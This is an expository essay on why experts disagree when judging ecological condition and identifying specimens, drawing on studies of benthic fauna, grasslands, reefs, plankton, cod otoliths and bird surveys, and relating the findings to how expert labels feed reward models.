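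Thompson and colleagues think the most likely cause is that ecologists have no shared knowledge of how animals in fresher water respond to stress. They base this on the lists of indicator species the experts used. Some species tolerate pollution, so a sample full of them suggests damage, while sensitive species suggest health. In 2008, more than half the experts named the same 14 tolerant groups and 8 sensitive ones. In brackish water, at least half the panel agreed on only three groups, all tolerant. In fresh water, no group appeared on more than two of the seven lists.

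Experts even disagreed about whether two abundant brackish species, a small crustacean and a clam, were tolerant or sensitive. This is a question of fact that laboratory tests and field surveys could answer.

The indicator lists are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it. Samples with nine species have fewer possible indicators than samples with 31, so we should expect shorter shared lists. Experts can also produce the same ranking from different indicators if those indicators rise and fall together. Thompson and colleagues say they cannot draw a firm conclusion about the cause because they could not measure how each expert combined the evidence.

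There is also a way for differences in values to stay hidden in one habitat and appear in another. Recall the ecologist who gives a meadow 1 point for every 10% of plant cover and 0.25 for each rare species, and the colleague who gives 0.5 and 1. Suppose cover, counted in tenths, and the number of rare species vary equally from meadow to meadow. The correlation between the two ecologists' scores then depends on how the two qualities are related:

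| Correlation between cover and rare species | Correlation between the two ecologists' scores |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.65 |
| −0.5 | 0.24 |

The ecologists' values are the same in all three rows, so agreement could be high in salty water just because the things ecologists care about tend to occur together there. Weisberg and colleagues suspected this because their experts often disagreed about how important each criterion was but still reached similar conclusions.

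One expert in the later study proposed a version of this idea. Some of the panel relied mainly on general measures such as the number of species, others on particular indicator species, and perhaps the two approaches led to the same answer only in salty water. Thompson and colleagues checked three general measures and three indicators, and found that the correlations between them were generally low in every habitat and not much higher in salty water. That counts against the idea, though six measures cannot represent everything the experts considered.

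### A dissenter and a split in the panel

In Thompson and colleagues' study, the freshwater ranking by one ecologist, Expert I, had a correlation of −0.28 with the median ranking of the others. A reliability model that allows negative weights might reverse this expert's labels, but the study has no independent measure of condition to show who was wrong. With only 20 samples, a correlation this size could also be due to chance.

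The individual scores show that reversing Expert I's scores would be a mistake even by the panel's own standard. Someone who had read the scale upside down would have disagreed with the others about the samples they thought worst, but Expert I rated two of those samples highly disturbed, as several colleagues did. The disagreement came from other samples, including two that Expert I rated highly disturbed and five of the seven experts rated undisturbed.

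Five of the freshwater samples contained animals typical of underwater plants, as one expert noticed. Thompson and colleagues report that the experts varied about as much on these samples as on the rest, but the scores reveal a pattern in who disagreed with whom:

| Expert | Average category, five plant samples | Average category, other 15 samples |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| D | 3.0 | 2.1 |
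| J | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| B | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| C | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| I | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| H | 1.2 | 2.5 |

A higher number means more disturbance. Experts A, D and J thought the plant samples were worse than the others, and C, H and I thought they were better. This pattern may be partly luck, because it rests on five samples and was found only after someone looked through the data. But the rankings also suggest that the panel was split. A, D and J correlate at 0.81 to 0.94 with each other, close to the level in salty water, and at no more than 0.07 with H. If everyone had been guessing, all the pairs would have agreed about equally badly.

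So at least part of the freshwater disagreement probably came from experts having different ideas about what the animals indicate, rather than from a general lack of knowledge. Those ideas could be about facts, such as whether the animals around underwater plants tolerate pollution. They could also be about values, if some experts think a plant bed is better for a delta to have than bare mud. Nobody asked the experts which it was, but a researcher could work out from the scores what to ask them.

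A single reliability score for each person would be misleading. Expert B's ranking had a correlation of −0.03 with the median in brackish water, the lowest on that panel, and 0.57 in fresh water, one of the highest.

### The same order on different scales

Expert B also put every freshwater sample in the same category, moderately disturbed, but ranked the samples much as others did. In the discussion afterwards, one expert, presumably B, explained that the whole delta is disturbed. Another compared the samples with richer waters elsewhere on the west coast. Most of the others used the San Francisco Estuary, or just the 20 samples, as their standard.

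These experts could agree about the mud and still choose different categories, because they had different baselines. The experts thought that clearer instructions about the baseline might have improved agreement on categories, but not on rankings. Even the improvement in categories would probably have been small, since excluding Expert B raises the share of matching pairs in fresh water only from 39% to 41%.

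*Assessing coastal benthic macrofauna community condition using best professional judgement* (Teixeira, Borja and colleagues, 2010) reports that experts agreed better on the order of samples than on their categories. Sixteen ecologists, four each from the west and east coasts of the United States and the Atlantic and Mediterranean coasts of Europe, judged 12 samples from each region. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.85 with the median ranking, and it made no clear difference whether the samples came from an expert's home region. Agreement on categories was also good, with an average weighted kappa of 0.65, a measure that penalises large misses more than small ones.

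Two of the sixteen experts ranked the samples similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but usually assigned them different categories. The expert from the US east coast was stricter than the one from the European Atlantic, choosing a worse category for 38 of the 48 samples and the same category for the other ten. For 35% of the samples, they disagreed about whether the condition was broadly good or bad. If a reward model were trained on comparisons, the two experts' judgments would mostly agree, even though their category labels mostly differ.

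Some differences in scale came from habits that had little to do with the seabed. Several experts assumed that the samples covered the whole range from good to bad and divided their ranked lists into four parts. Others matched each sample to their own idea of each category. When a sample fell between two categories, some always chose the worse one.

However, a difference in scale can also reflect a difference in the criteria experts use. Teixeira and colleagues found that the two consistently lenient experts used an average of 2.8 criteria, while the two consistently strict experts used 5.0. The lenient experts often ignored tolerant species, sensitive species or both. This is weak evidence, with only two experts in each group, but it is a reason not to rescale every expert's marks automatically on the assumption that nothing is lost.

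### Scoring imaginary sites

In all of these studies, experts had to work out what a list of animals implied about a place they could not see. In *Quantifying ecosystem quality by modeling multi-attribute expert opinion*, Sinclair, Griffioen and colleagues (2015) removed most of this uncertainty by inventing the places. Each expert received 15 cards, each describing an imaginary grassland in south-eastern Australia by eight attributes, including the cover of the main native grass, the variety of native herbs, the cover of exotic plants and the amount of bare ground. The experts ranked the cards and then scored them from 0 (the worst site they could imagine) to 100 (the best).

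The attributes were printed on the card, so nobody could miscount a species or overlook a weed. The question let experts consider a site's value as habitat, its diversity, its beauty, its importance to conservation agencies, or simply how much they liked the vegetation. They had to ignore the cost of improving the site and its likely future. Experts could therefore disagree because they valued different things, but they could also still disagree about some facts. For example, two experts could read that a site had 20% bare ground and disagree about which animals could live there.

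Sinclair and colleagues gave all the experts the same few very good and very bad sites, alongside a varying selection of others, to put everyone on a common scale. They then trained a model made of 20 regression trees on the individual scores. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. The first might be whether native herbs cover more than a certain percentage of the ground. Each answer determines the next question, until the site is placed in a group of similar sites with a typical score. They trained each tree on a different random sample of the data and averaged the results of all 20 to get the final score. Trees suit this task because they allow the importance of one attribute to depend on another, which a fixed set of weights does not.

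The result is very close to a pooled reward model, because it does not track which expert gave which score. Sinclair and colleagues found that using too few experts gave relatively poor results and that more than twenty was appropriate for this grassland. According to the Arthur Rylah Institute, the Australian government research centre behind the work, 65 experts contributed to the grassland model.

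Sinclair, Bruce and colleagues (2018), in *A condition metric for Eucalyptus woodland derived from expert evaluations*, applied the method to woodland, with 13 attributes and 30 trees. They also asked the managers of 13 woodland reserves to judge the reserves' quality independently. On a map that placed evaluators with similar judgments close together, the model was near the centre of the group. It therefore represented the managers reasonably well, but its central position does not show how much they disagreed with each other.

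*Rangeland condition metrics for the Gobi Desert, derived from stakeholder evaluations* (Avirmed, White and colleagues, 2018) provides a rough measure of that distance. The study used the same method for five ecosystems in Mongolia, with 94 participants who included herders, botanists, wildlife specialists and conservation officials. On card scores held back from training, the models used the attributes on the cards to explain 40% to 64% of the variation in individual scores. Differences between people could account for at most the remaining 36% to 60%, which also includes model error and inconsistency within each person. No one scored the same card twice, so these three parts cannot be separated.

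In a second test, up to 15 people visited real desert plots and scored them. The models' predictions explained 68% to 82% of the variation in the median score for each plot, but only 17% to 29% of the variation in individual scores. The ratio between these figures suggests that only about a quarter to a third of the variation in individual scores came from differences between the plots, and that most of it came from people giving different scores to the same plot.

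People differed a great deal in both settings, but the comparison does not show that they disagreed more in the field because they saw different things there. The cards covered a much wider range of conditions, including imaginary sites better than any real one, so differences between sites explained more of the variation in the card ratings. The field also had no shared set of very good and very bad sites to keep people's scales aligned.

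Before training the final models, Avirmed and colleagues removed the scores of five to nine people per ecosystem for being too far from the consensus. To set the cutoff, they simulated people who scored at random, then removed anyone whose typical distance from the model's prediction was greater than that of three-quarters of the simulated people. They acknowledge that someone this far from the consensus may have a valid and well-considered opinion, may know too little about the ecosystem, or may have misunderstood the task, and that it is impossible to tell which from the data alone.

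If the aim is to remove ignorance while keeping unusual values, this rule tends to do the reverse. By construction, about three out of four people who scored at random would pass. Someone who carefully ranked the sites in the opposite order to everyone else would usually be further from the consensus than a guesser, and would probably be removed.

*Stakeholders from diverse backgrounds make similar judgments about ecological condition and collapse* (Batpurev, Sinclair and colleagues, 2022) compared how 92 herders, botanists, wildlife experts and policy staff judged written descriptions of Gobi sites. Individuals varied, but the systematic differences between occupations were relatively small, even though grazing is contested there and herders' obvious interest in it might lead them to value different things. Because most of the variation lies within each occupation, a developer who recruited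 one herder, one botanist and one official could not be sure of capturing the range of views.

### Experts grading a chatbot

As with a card, everything the expert has to judge in a chatbot's answer is on the page. Yet when the strict and lenient psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study rated how clear the chatbot was about its own limits, they could have given the same rating to at most 28 of the 360 responses, or 8%.

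Asking the two psychiatrists to compare pairs of responses directly would be a better test of whether they differed only in strictness than comparing their rankings. If the strict psychiatrist usually preferred the responses that the lenient one had marked 5, the two would have similar priorities and different thresholds. Their rankings would not reveal this, because the strict psychiatrist gave nearly all the responses the same rating. If the lenient psychiatrist used 3, 4 and 5 equally often, the rank correlation would be at most about 0.36, even if the two agreed perfectly about which responses were better.

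Jafari and colleagues attribute the gap to values, since the strict psychiatrist insisted on an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. But that requirement may rest on a factual belief. The strict psychiatrist may think that people in distress forget they are talking to a machine unless reminded, while the lenient one may think that a recommendation to seek professional help is enough to prevent this. A trial could compare the two kinds of response. If reminders made no difference to users and the strict psychiatrist still insisted on them, perhaps as a matter of honesty, the disagreement would be about values.

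### Tests that separate the causes

The most direct way to test whether experts disagree about facts is to give them all the missing information and ask again. Teixeira and colleagues withheld the exact locations of their samples from the experts. Many of the US east coast samples came from coarse sediment exposed to strong waves or currents, where few species live even without pollution. Some experts saw the low number of species and marked the sites as stressed. Others recognised animals that thrive in rough water and so expected fewer species. Knowing the location might have led the two groups to agree.

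Shared information might not have resolved the disagreement completely, because the instructions were also ambiguous. They listed natural stress among the causes that could make a site "affected", so an expert who knew about the waves could still mark down a wave-swept site. Shared information can resolve a dispute about what happened at a site, but the experts also need to know whether natural stress is supposed to count.

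In a conference call after the exercise, many of the experts who had departed from the median said that hearing the others' views would have moved them towards it. That suggests their disagreement was partly factual, but nobody scored the samples again. *An assessment of marine, estuarine, and riverine habitat vulnerability to climate change*, a US study, has a design that would show such a shift. Fifteen experts first read the same summary of the evidence on each habitat, scored the habitat independently, and rated the quality of the available data. After seeing how the scores compared, they scored the habitats again at a workshop.

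With a design like this, researchers can measure how much each step reduces disagreement. If experts converge after reading the same summary but before meeting, they probably disagreed because they lacked information. Convergence after a discussion is harder to interpret, since a dissenter may have learned something or may just have given way. Researchers can check by writing down the argument that seemed to persuade people and showing it to experts who were not at the meeting. If those experts also change their scores, social pressure is unlikely to be the explanation.

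To distinguish experts who rank items differently from those who only use the scale differently, each expert should both rank and score the items, and all of them should judge a few of the same very good and very bad ones. The Gobi project shows how strongly the surrounding items affect scores. In two of its three ecosystems, the average card scores for real desert plots were closely related to the average field scores, but much lower. In the True Desert ecosystem, a plot that scored 60 in the field would typically score about 41 as a card. One likely reason is that the card sets included sites better than any in nature, which made ordinary plots look poor.

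Stated reasons help most when they show what would change the expert's mind. If an ecologist gives a site a lower score because of a clam, we can ask whether the score would rise if the clam proved sensitive to pollution. If it would, the objection rests on a fact. If the ecologist objects to the clam because it came from another continent, its tolerance of pollution is irrelevant. But people can invent reasons afterwards, as they did when Wu asked them to explain choices they had not made, so it is better to check stated reasons against further judgments.

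Imaginary sites make it easy to separate an expert's values from their factual beliefs. Suppose an expert says that an invasive mussel is the problem at a site. The researcher can prepare two cards that list the same animals in the same numbers, but label the mussel native on one card and introduced on the other. If the expert gives the introduced version a lower mark, they care about the mussel's origin and not only about its effect on the number of species. The expert might still assume that an introduced mussel will spread and do harm later, which is a factual belief, so the instructions should say whether to consider the site's future.

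Pairs of cards that differ in one attribute are also a more efficient way to learn what an individual expert values. The Australian grassland cards had eight attributes, and each expert scored 15 cards. Even the simplest model, with one weight for each attribute and a constant, has nine parameters, which leaves only six scores for estimating the expert's inconsistency. Fifteen scores per expert were enough to model the whole group, but not to model each person dependably. A developer who suspects that experts disagree about one or two attributes should vary those and hold the rest fixed.

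Researchers can ask experts for factual predictions separately from their overall judgments. In *Expert predictions of changes in vegetation condition reveal perceived risks*, 29 experts ranked and scored imaginary patches of vegetation by their present and future contribution to the survival of biodiversity. Twenty-five of them also built histograms to estimate how likely different future values of individual attributes were. If two experts predict the same future for a patch but score that future differently, their predictions cannot explain the difference. If their predictions differ, the researcher can show both the same future and see whether they still score it differently.

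## Whether agreement shows who is right

Researchers can't check an identification by turning over a coral in an old photograph or getting DNA from an empty plankton shell. When experts disagree about such a specimen, researchers usually accept the majority's answer. Whether they should depends on why the majority agrees.

### Agreement with others and with oneself

Suppose a point in a reef photograph shows either turf algae or a crust, and every expert has a 70% chance of calling it turf. Two experts then agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. One expert who labels the point twice, having forgotten the first answer, also gives the same answer 58% of the time. If all labels are independent draws from the same probabilities, experts agree with each other as often as with themselves, however hard the photographs are.

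Now suppose one expert calls the point turf with probability p and another with probability q. With two possible answers,

average self-consistency − between-expert agreement = (p − q)².

Suppose two experts judge the same pair of options repeatedly and independently, and they choose the first option with probabilities p = 0.9 and q = 0.3. They repeat their own answers 82% and 58% of the time, an average of 70%, but agree with each other only 34% of the time. The 36-point gap equals (p − q)², so it indicates a stable difference between the experts, but it does not show whose answers are better.

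The test needs the self-consistency of both experts. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.7, both experts lean towards turf, but the second is less consistent, and they agree 66% of the time. That is 16 points below the steadier expert's self-consistency of 82%, but only 4 points below the average for the two. Repeating the questions too soon can exaggerate the shortfall, because experts who remember their earlier answers look too consistent. Waiting too long can hide it, because experts whose standards have changed look less consistent.

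### Coral reefs and local knowledge

In the reef study by Beijbom and colleagues, the local specialists matched their own earlier labels better than the visiting experts did. Those labels were at least a year old, so memory probably helped the specialists little. The gap in kappa was small for coral as a group (0.90 for specialists, 0.84 for visitors) but about 0.2 for turf algae (0.62 and 0.43) and for naming the common coral genera (0.79 and 0.59).

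No visitor labelled a reef twice, so the visitors' consistency with themselves is unknown. If they shared the specialist's view of turf and were just less consistent, their kappa with themselves would have to be about 0.43²/0.62 = 0.30 to produce the observed result. That is low, but possible for people working from photographs of an unfamiliar reef. However, inconsistency alone would not easily explain the visitors' large errors in estimating turf cover, so at least some of them must have been consistently biased in one direction.

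Local familiarity is another possible cause, since most of the visitors had never been to the reefs they were labelling. The design supports this to some extent, because four of the six experts were each the specialist on one reef and a visitor on the other three, so a general lack of skill cannot explain much of the gap. In an earlier survey by Ninio and colleagues, differences between observers added only about half a percentage point to the margin of error for algae. Beijbom and colleagues give two main reasons why their own results differed. Every observer in the earlier survey knew the area, and that survey counted all algae as one group, whereas most of the algae mistakes in the newer study confused one group of algae with another.

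A specialist's familiarity with a reef may also mean that they know the reef better, or only that they know their own habits, which count as accuracy when the reference is their own earlier work. At Moorea in French Polynesia, the original labels had no category for bare rock. The specialist treated such surfaces as covered by crustose coralline algae, while some of the visiting experts labelled them bare. The researchers noticed this and changed all the "bare" labels before the analysis, but any habits they didn't notice still lower the visitors' measured accuracy. A second specialist on each reef would help separate these explanations. If two specialists agreed about turf as well as one specialist agrees with their own earlier labels, knowledge of the reef would be the likely cause. If they agreed only as well as the visitors did, the reference would mostly reflect one person's habits.

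The reference may also contain mistakes. In Taiwan's Nanwan Bay, the specialist's old labels gave a different cover for one coral genus than the specialist's new labels or those of any of three visitors. Beijbom and colleagues suspect the old labels were wrong.

### What "consensus" means in plankton studies

An experiment with dinoflagellates, single-celled plankton that can cause harmful algal blooms, seems to show a much larger shortfall. Trained people repeated their own labels 67% to 83% of the time but reached only 43% consensus with one another. *Species identification by conservation practitioners using online images* (Austen, Bindemann and colleagues, 2018) describes the 43% as expert consensus on the names of specimens that one of the researchers had labelled and an independent taxonomist had confirmed.

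That description leaves open whether the 43% counts pairs of experts who agreed or specimens on which everyone agreed. Suppose each specimen has two plausible names, and every expert favours the same one, giving it 85% of the time. Each expert then repeats about 75% of their own labels, which is in the middle of the reported range. Five such experts will all agree on only 0.85⁵ = 44% of specimens, even though they have no stable differences. Two such experts, however, would agree on about 75% of specimens. If the 43% refers to pairs, it is around 30 points below that, and personal differences must be considerable.

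Results for diatoms, another group of single-celled algae, show that unanimity is a strict standard. In *Quantitative comparison of taxa and taxon concepts in the diatom genus Fragilariopsis*, twelve people identified 501 specimens, some from samples that the researchers chose for their difficulty. All twelve agreed on 33% of the specimens, and at least nine agreed on 84%.

A later experiment with larger plankton measured both kinds of consistency. In *Is the consistency of expert-level taxonomic identifications a significant source of error*, Culverhouse, MacLeod and colleagues had analysts from six marine laboratories identify and count the animals in six samples, then repeat the task on another day. The samples contained more than 700 specimens. A third of the analysts had an intraclass correlation below 0.80, on a scale where 1 means that repeated counts match perfectly. The researchers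 attribute over 83% of the variance in the category counts to inconsistency within individual analysts, and suggest that this inconsistency is the root cause of disagreement between experts.

*Automatic Visual Plankton Identification* (Culverhouse and Benfield, 2011) gives a rather different impression of what appears to be the same experiment. The experts among the 21 analysts had self-correlations above 0.9, while the novices' ranged from 0.03 to 0.76. Differences between analysts were large.

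Both accounts can be true, because a few erratic people can supply most of the variance. Suppose 14 analysts each have a within-person variance of 1 and the other seven each have a variance of 25, for an average of 9. If the variance between analysts is 1.8, inconsistency within people accounts for 9/10.8, or 83%, of the total. Among the 14 steady analysts alone, it accounts for 1/2.8, or 36%, and most of the variance comes from stable differences between them. The 83% is therefore weak evidence that experienced experts disagree mainly because they waver. Counts by category also conceal some disagreement. An analyst who mistakes ten animals of species A for species B, and ten of B for A, reports the same totals as someone who made no mistakes.

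### Mistakes that experts share

A majority is strong evidence when experts make their mistakes independently, as Dawid and Skene's method assumes. A study of planktonic foraminifera, single-celled sea creatures with shells, gives reason to doubt that assumption. In *Reproducibility of species recognition in modern planktonic foraminifera*, Al-Sabouni, Fenton and colleagues (2018) asked 21 researchers to identify the species of the same shells from the North Atlantic seabed, 300 from each of two size ranges. Some worked with shells glued to slides, some with photographs, and three with both.

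The researchers traced who had taught each participant and who had taught the teacher, and grouped the participants into schools. People from the same school generally gave more similar names than people from different schools, and self-taught participants rarely came close to the panel's consensus. This comparison applies the earlier test to schools instead of individuals. If schools made no difference, people would agree no more within a school than between schools. Al-Sabouni and colleagues call for larger samples before drawing a firm conclusion, especially since only two schools had more than one member in the photograph test.

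An older blind test that they describe found much larger differences. Four experienced researchers with opposing views of the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous received the same unlabelled sediment samples. Each found between 45 and 59 species in the samples from before the extinction, but only 16 names appeared on all four lists. This result is harder to interpret, however, because the researchers had prepared the sediment in different ways and so were not all looking at the same specimens.

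If schools do differ, a majority may only show which teacher had the most students. For scores, there is a formula for the effect of shared errors. If every expert's error has the same variance and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, then the average of n experts is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. At ρ = 0.3, a panel of nine is worth 2.6 independent experts, and no panel of any size is worth more than 3.3.

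The consensus in Al-Sabouni and colleagues' study was sometimes weak. The winning name for a shell could have as little as 19% of the votes, and alphabetical order settled the ties on 11 shells. One participant took the test three times and seems to have had three votes.

A dissenting label can be a consistent judgment rather than a slip. After a year, the same participant gave 96% of the larger shells the same name as before. Nobody on the panel matched the consensus on more than about 86% of shells, so this person must have given at least 10% of them the same dissenting name twice. A stable agreement score can also hide a change in what someone believes. A less experienced participant repeated only 68% of their own names but matched the consensus on about 74% of shells both times, because their agreement with it rose for some species and fell for others.

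In *Factors affecting consistency and accuracy in identifying modern macroperforate planktonic foraminifera*, Fenton, Baranowski and colleagues (2018) gave 23 people the same species list and training to try to remove the differences between schools. Most were students on a short course, and the four teachers took the test too. The teachers scored 79% and the others 57%. But the answer key was the teachers' consensus, reached with help from another expert where they disagreed, so part of their lead may come from a shared approach rather than from being right more often.

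People could largely tell which of their answers matched the answer key. On the shells they felt sure about, the teachers scored 93% and the others 75%. Adding a confidence rating to any label takes little effort, and a hesitant majority should count for less than a confident one. But confidence here predicted agreement with the teachers, and it could have done so even if the teachers had shared a mistake.

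Some survey teams deliberately train people to agree. For the New South Wales images in *Australian sea-floor survey data, with images and expert annotations*, students could start labelling only after they matched their trainer at least 85% of the time, which typically took two to three weeks. This is a sensible way to produce consistent data, but later agreement between trainer and students is then evidence that the training worked, and very little evidence that the trainer was right.

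Misleading items produce shared mistakes too. Austen and colleagues asked 17 licensed great crested newt surveyors to sort 80 photographs of four newt species. The photographs came from websites, and the researchers took the websites' names for them as correct. By that standard, the participants were right 83% of the time on average. All 17 were right on 18 photographs, compared with the two or three expected if their mistakes had been independent.

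The mistakes were evidently concentrated on hard photographs, where a majority vote is much less reliable than 83% accuracy would suggest. One photograph, labelled a palmate newt on the website, showed only the animal's head, and just two of the 17 participants gave that name. Either most of the licence holders failed to recognise the newt or the website had mislabelled it, and counting votes cannot show which.

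Unanimity was a better sign that an answer was right. All 18 unanimous answers matched the name on the website. That result is still compatible with an error rate of up to 15%, and 13 of the 18 photographs showed males in breeding condition, which are easy to name from their crests, colours or webbed feet. The panel was therefore most reliable on photographs that usually needed only one expert.

There was also no obvious way to pick out the best members. Neither years of experience nor participants' ratings of their own skill reliably predicted their accuracy, although 17 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect of experience. The licence itself depends on other experts' opinions, because applicants need a reference from an existing licence holder but do not have to show that they can identify newts.

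### Animals that experts overlook

In most of these studies, the experts knew which object they had to name, but in photographs of the deep seabed they have to notice the animal first. *Comparison of image annotation data generated by multiple investigators for benthic ecology* (Durden, Bett and colleagues, 2016) compared three investigators who had searched about 28,000 images for 73 kinds of large animal. All three had examined 650 of the images. They detected an estimated 77% of the animals and correctly classified 95% of those they detected, so they recorded 73% of the animals correctly (0.77 × 0.95). About six out of seven failures were animals they had overlooked.

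Comparing names alone would miss this problem. If two investigators each find 77% of the animals independently, both find the same 59% and at least one finds 95%. Only about 63% of the animals on either list are then on both, although the investigators hardly ever disagree about what a shared animal is.

Detection also varied from 12% to 100% between kinds of animal. If three investigators working independently each noticed only 12% of the animals of one kind, about two-thirds of those animals would escape all three. They would be on nobody's list, so the investigators would appear to agree that they were absent. If some animals are so well camouflaged that everyone tends to miss the same ones, all three would miss an even larger share.

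The three investigators' records gave significantly different animal densities and communities, largely because the investigators had missed common animals at different rates. Durden and colleagues recommend assigning images to investigators at random. Otherwise, if one person labels the northern half of a survey and another the southern half, the seabed will appear to differ between the halves when only the investigators' attention did.

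Preference labels have the same weakness. If an ecologist prefers one site to another because they overlooked the rare sponges at the second, their recorded choice will make it look as if they place little value on sponges. Even a record of what each expert saw would reveal the oversight only if someone else had noticed the sponges.

### When wrong labels change the result

Many label errors have little effect on the quantity researchers want to know. Climate scientists use counts of foraminifera to estimate past sea temperatures, so Al-Sabouni and colleagues converted each participant's count of the larger shells into a temperature. The counts from the glued shells gave an average of 22.4°C and the consensus gave 22.3°C, compared with a measured temperature of 21.8°C. One participant who differed widely from the consensus still got nearly the same temperature. The researchers think people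 mostly confused species that live in water of similar temperature or that have little influence on the calculation.

The errors pushed eight participants' temperature estimates outside the method's usual margin of error, about 1°C. Measures of diversity varied more. Participants' species counts for this one sample spanned much of the range that scientists have found across the Atlantic at the same latitude.

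*Deep learning‐based ecological analysis of camera trap images* (2026) tested how wrong labels affect neural networks. The researchers used 82,300 expert-labelled photographs of 47 species from an African savannah and 40,308 of 29 species from an Asian dry forest. They trained networks on the experts' labels, varied the share of wrong labels and the amount of training data, and compared ecological measures based on the networks' labels with those based on the experts' labels.

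The estimated number of species hardly changed with up to 10% wrong labels, or with half the training data. Estimates of how widely each species occurs and what times of day it is active were less robust, because the networks lost the most accuracy on less common species and on those that look alike. The choice of network did not affect the ecological measures, so the researchers advise putting effort into large, clean training sets before trying many designs.

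Label errors distorted the species count in the plankton study but not in the camera-trap study, probably because the camera-trap study had much more data. In a sample of 300 shells, a single unusual name adds a species to the list. In tens of thousands of photographs, most species appear often enough for a network to recognise them at least once, even if it often misses them. The network can also choose only among the species in its training data, whereas taxonomists may divide the same shells into more or fewer species.

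The camera-trap study used the experts' own labels as its standard, so it could not detect mistakes that the experts shared. Shared mistakes are likely to harm a network more than the same number of scattered ones. If 10% of zebra photographs carry various wrong names, "zebra" is still by far the most common label for those animals. If every expert labels one antelope species as another, the network learns the wrong name, and more such labels only make it more confident.

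An expert's mistake does more damage to a learned reward if it changes how outcomes are ranked. An ecologist who confuses two worms that both tolerate pollution will probably give the site the same score anyway. But confusing a tolerant worm with a sensitive one could make a polluted site look healthy, and a system trained on that score would be rewarded for producing more sites like it.

### Limits on accuracy without known answers

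Disagreement limits how accurate experts can be, even if nobody knows the true answers. Two experts who give a specimen different names cannot both be right. If they agree on a share A of the specimens, their average accuracy is therefore at most

(1 + A) / 2.

The same limit applies to one expert's repeated labels. Someone who gives the same label again 67% of the time, like the least consistent people in the dinoflagellate experiment, can be right at most 83.5% of the time on average.

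A panel's average accuracy is highest if the most common name for every specimen is the true one. The foraminifera researchers matched the most common name on about 75% of the larger shells and 68% of the smaller ones, so their average accuracy cannot have been higher than that.

Agreement does not guarantee any minimum level of accuracy. *If AI writes the paper, who validates the plankton* gives the example of *Acartia margalefi*, a small crustacean that scientists long classified as a similar species, *Acartia clausi*, until it was formally described in 1976. Before then, two specialists from different schools could have given a specimen the same wrong name, and each could have repeated it years later.

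Agreement is better evidence when the experts had different teachers, used different methods or worked from different views of the specimen, because they are then less likely to share a mistake. Ruling out a shared mistake still takes evidence that does not depend on the experts' judgment, such as DNA from living specimens or a reference set with known answers. Researchers who can run only a few such checks should include some items on which everyone agrees, because checking only the disputed items would miss a case like *Acartia*.

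The upper limits apply only to questions with one true answer, such as the name of a species. If all the ecologists on a panel give a meadow the same health score, they may simply share a standard that other competent ecologists would reject.

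## Whether change over time is fatigue, drift or learning

Suppose an ecologist scores a meadow from a set of photographs and gives it 60, then some years later gives the same photographs 50. If the ecologist was tired the second time, the first score is better. If they had learned to spot an invasive weed in the meantime, the second is better. If they had only become stricter, each score is sound on its own scale, and the error comes from treating the two scales as the same.

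The timing of a change offers a clue. Fatigue should pass with a night's sleep, so differences that last for decades need another explanation.

### Six readers of cod ages

In *Long-term shifts in otolith age interpretations* (Campana, 2023), one experienced reader re-aged 906 Icelandic cod otoliths dating from 1929 to 2015. Six main readers had originally aged them, one after another. Each of the six did this work for at least eight years, ageing more than 10,000 otoliths a year. Until 1997, readers usually cracked the otolith and examined the broken face. Later readers cut a smooth section through it, and the reader who re-aged the 906 otoliths used sections for all of them.

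The original ages were higher. Among otoliths first read without sectioning, the average difference was 0.18 years for fish originally recorded as eight years old, and about two years for fish recorded as older than 14. Over the whole series, the average difference was 0.65 years up to 1967 and 0.17 years afterwards, with three readers in each period.

The individual reader mattered more than the method. Campana compared statistical models using AIC, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Adding the reader to the model improved the score by 22, compared with 2 for adding the method. One reader aged unsectioned otoliths for 13 years and sectioned ones for seven. This reader's age estimates were about a quarter of a year above the modern estimates in both periods, although sectioning made them much more precise.

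Much of the change in the record therefore probably happened when one reader replaced another, and could have happened even if no reader ever changed their own standard. But each reader worked in different years, so the effect of the reader also includes the effects of anything else that changed in those years, such as the laboratory's unwritten rules.

Part of the two-year gap is a statistical effect of how Campana chose and grouped the fish. The sample contained only fish originally recorded as eight or older, grouped by that original age. Because very old fish are rare, a fish recorded as 14 is more likely to be a younger fish read too high than an older one read too low. So even an unbiased reader's highest ages would tend to come down on a second reading.

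The published readings from before 1945 allow a rough check. Fish that the original readers aged at 12 or older were on average 1.4 years younger in the modern reading. Among fish that the modern reader aged at 12 or older, the original ages were only 0.6 years higher. Because both readers make mistakes, the first figure exaggerates the bias and the second probably understates it. The early readers therefore seem to have overestimated the ages of old fish by modern standards, by less than 1.4 years but probably by more than 0.6.

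Nobody knows the true ages of these fish, so the study shows how far the readers differed but not which was right. Campana still finds the results encouraging, because the bias was under a year for fish recorded as younger than 12, which made up 85% of the sample. In reward learning, the bias matters mainly when labels from different periods are combined. A reader who adds years to old fish still puts them in the right order, but a 12-year-old fish aged by an early reader can rank above a 13-year-old fish aged by a later one.

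### Counting birds with changing observers

Researchers can reread stored otoliths, but they can't recount the birds that sang in 1975. In the North American Breeding Bird Survey, which began in 1966, volunteers drive fixed routes of 39 kilometres and stop 50 times, counting every bird they see or hear within 400 metres for three minutes at each stop. If the counts rise, the reason may be that there are more birds or that the observers are better.

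In *Observer differences in the North American Breeding Bird Survey*, Sauer, Peterjohn and Link (1994) examined 369 species and found that observers differed in how many birds they counted for half of them. For many species, later observers tended to count more birds than earlier ones, so an analysis that ignores who did the counting makes population trends look better than they are.

Individual observers also improve after their first year on a route, perhaps because they get to know the stops. Suppose an observer counts 90 birds in the first year and 100 in each of the next four, while the population stays the same. A trend line fitted to the logarithms of these counts rises by 2.1% a year. Kendall, Peterjohn and Sauer (1996) tested for this in *First-Time Observer Effects in the North American Breeding Bird Survey* by removing every observer's first year on each route. The average trend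 fell for 415 of 459 species, by a mean of 1.8 percentage points a year. An error of that size would make a population that had shrunk by 30% over 20 years look stable.

The effect was much smaller in the official estimates, which gave less weight to routes where observers changed often. Removing observers' first years lowered the trend for 275 of 416 species, and the median change was only 0.28 points a year. Still, 31 species went from an apparent increase to an apparent decline, and 12 went the other way.

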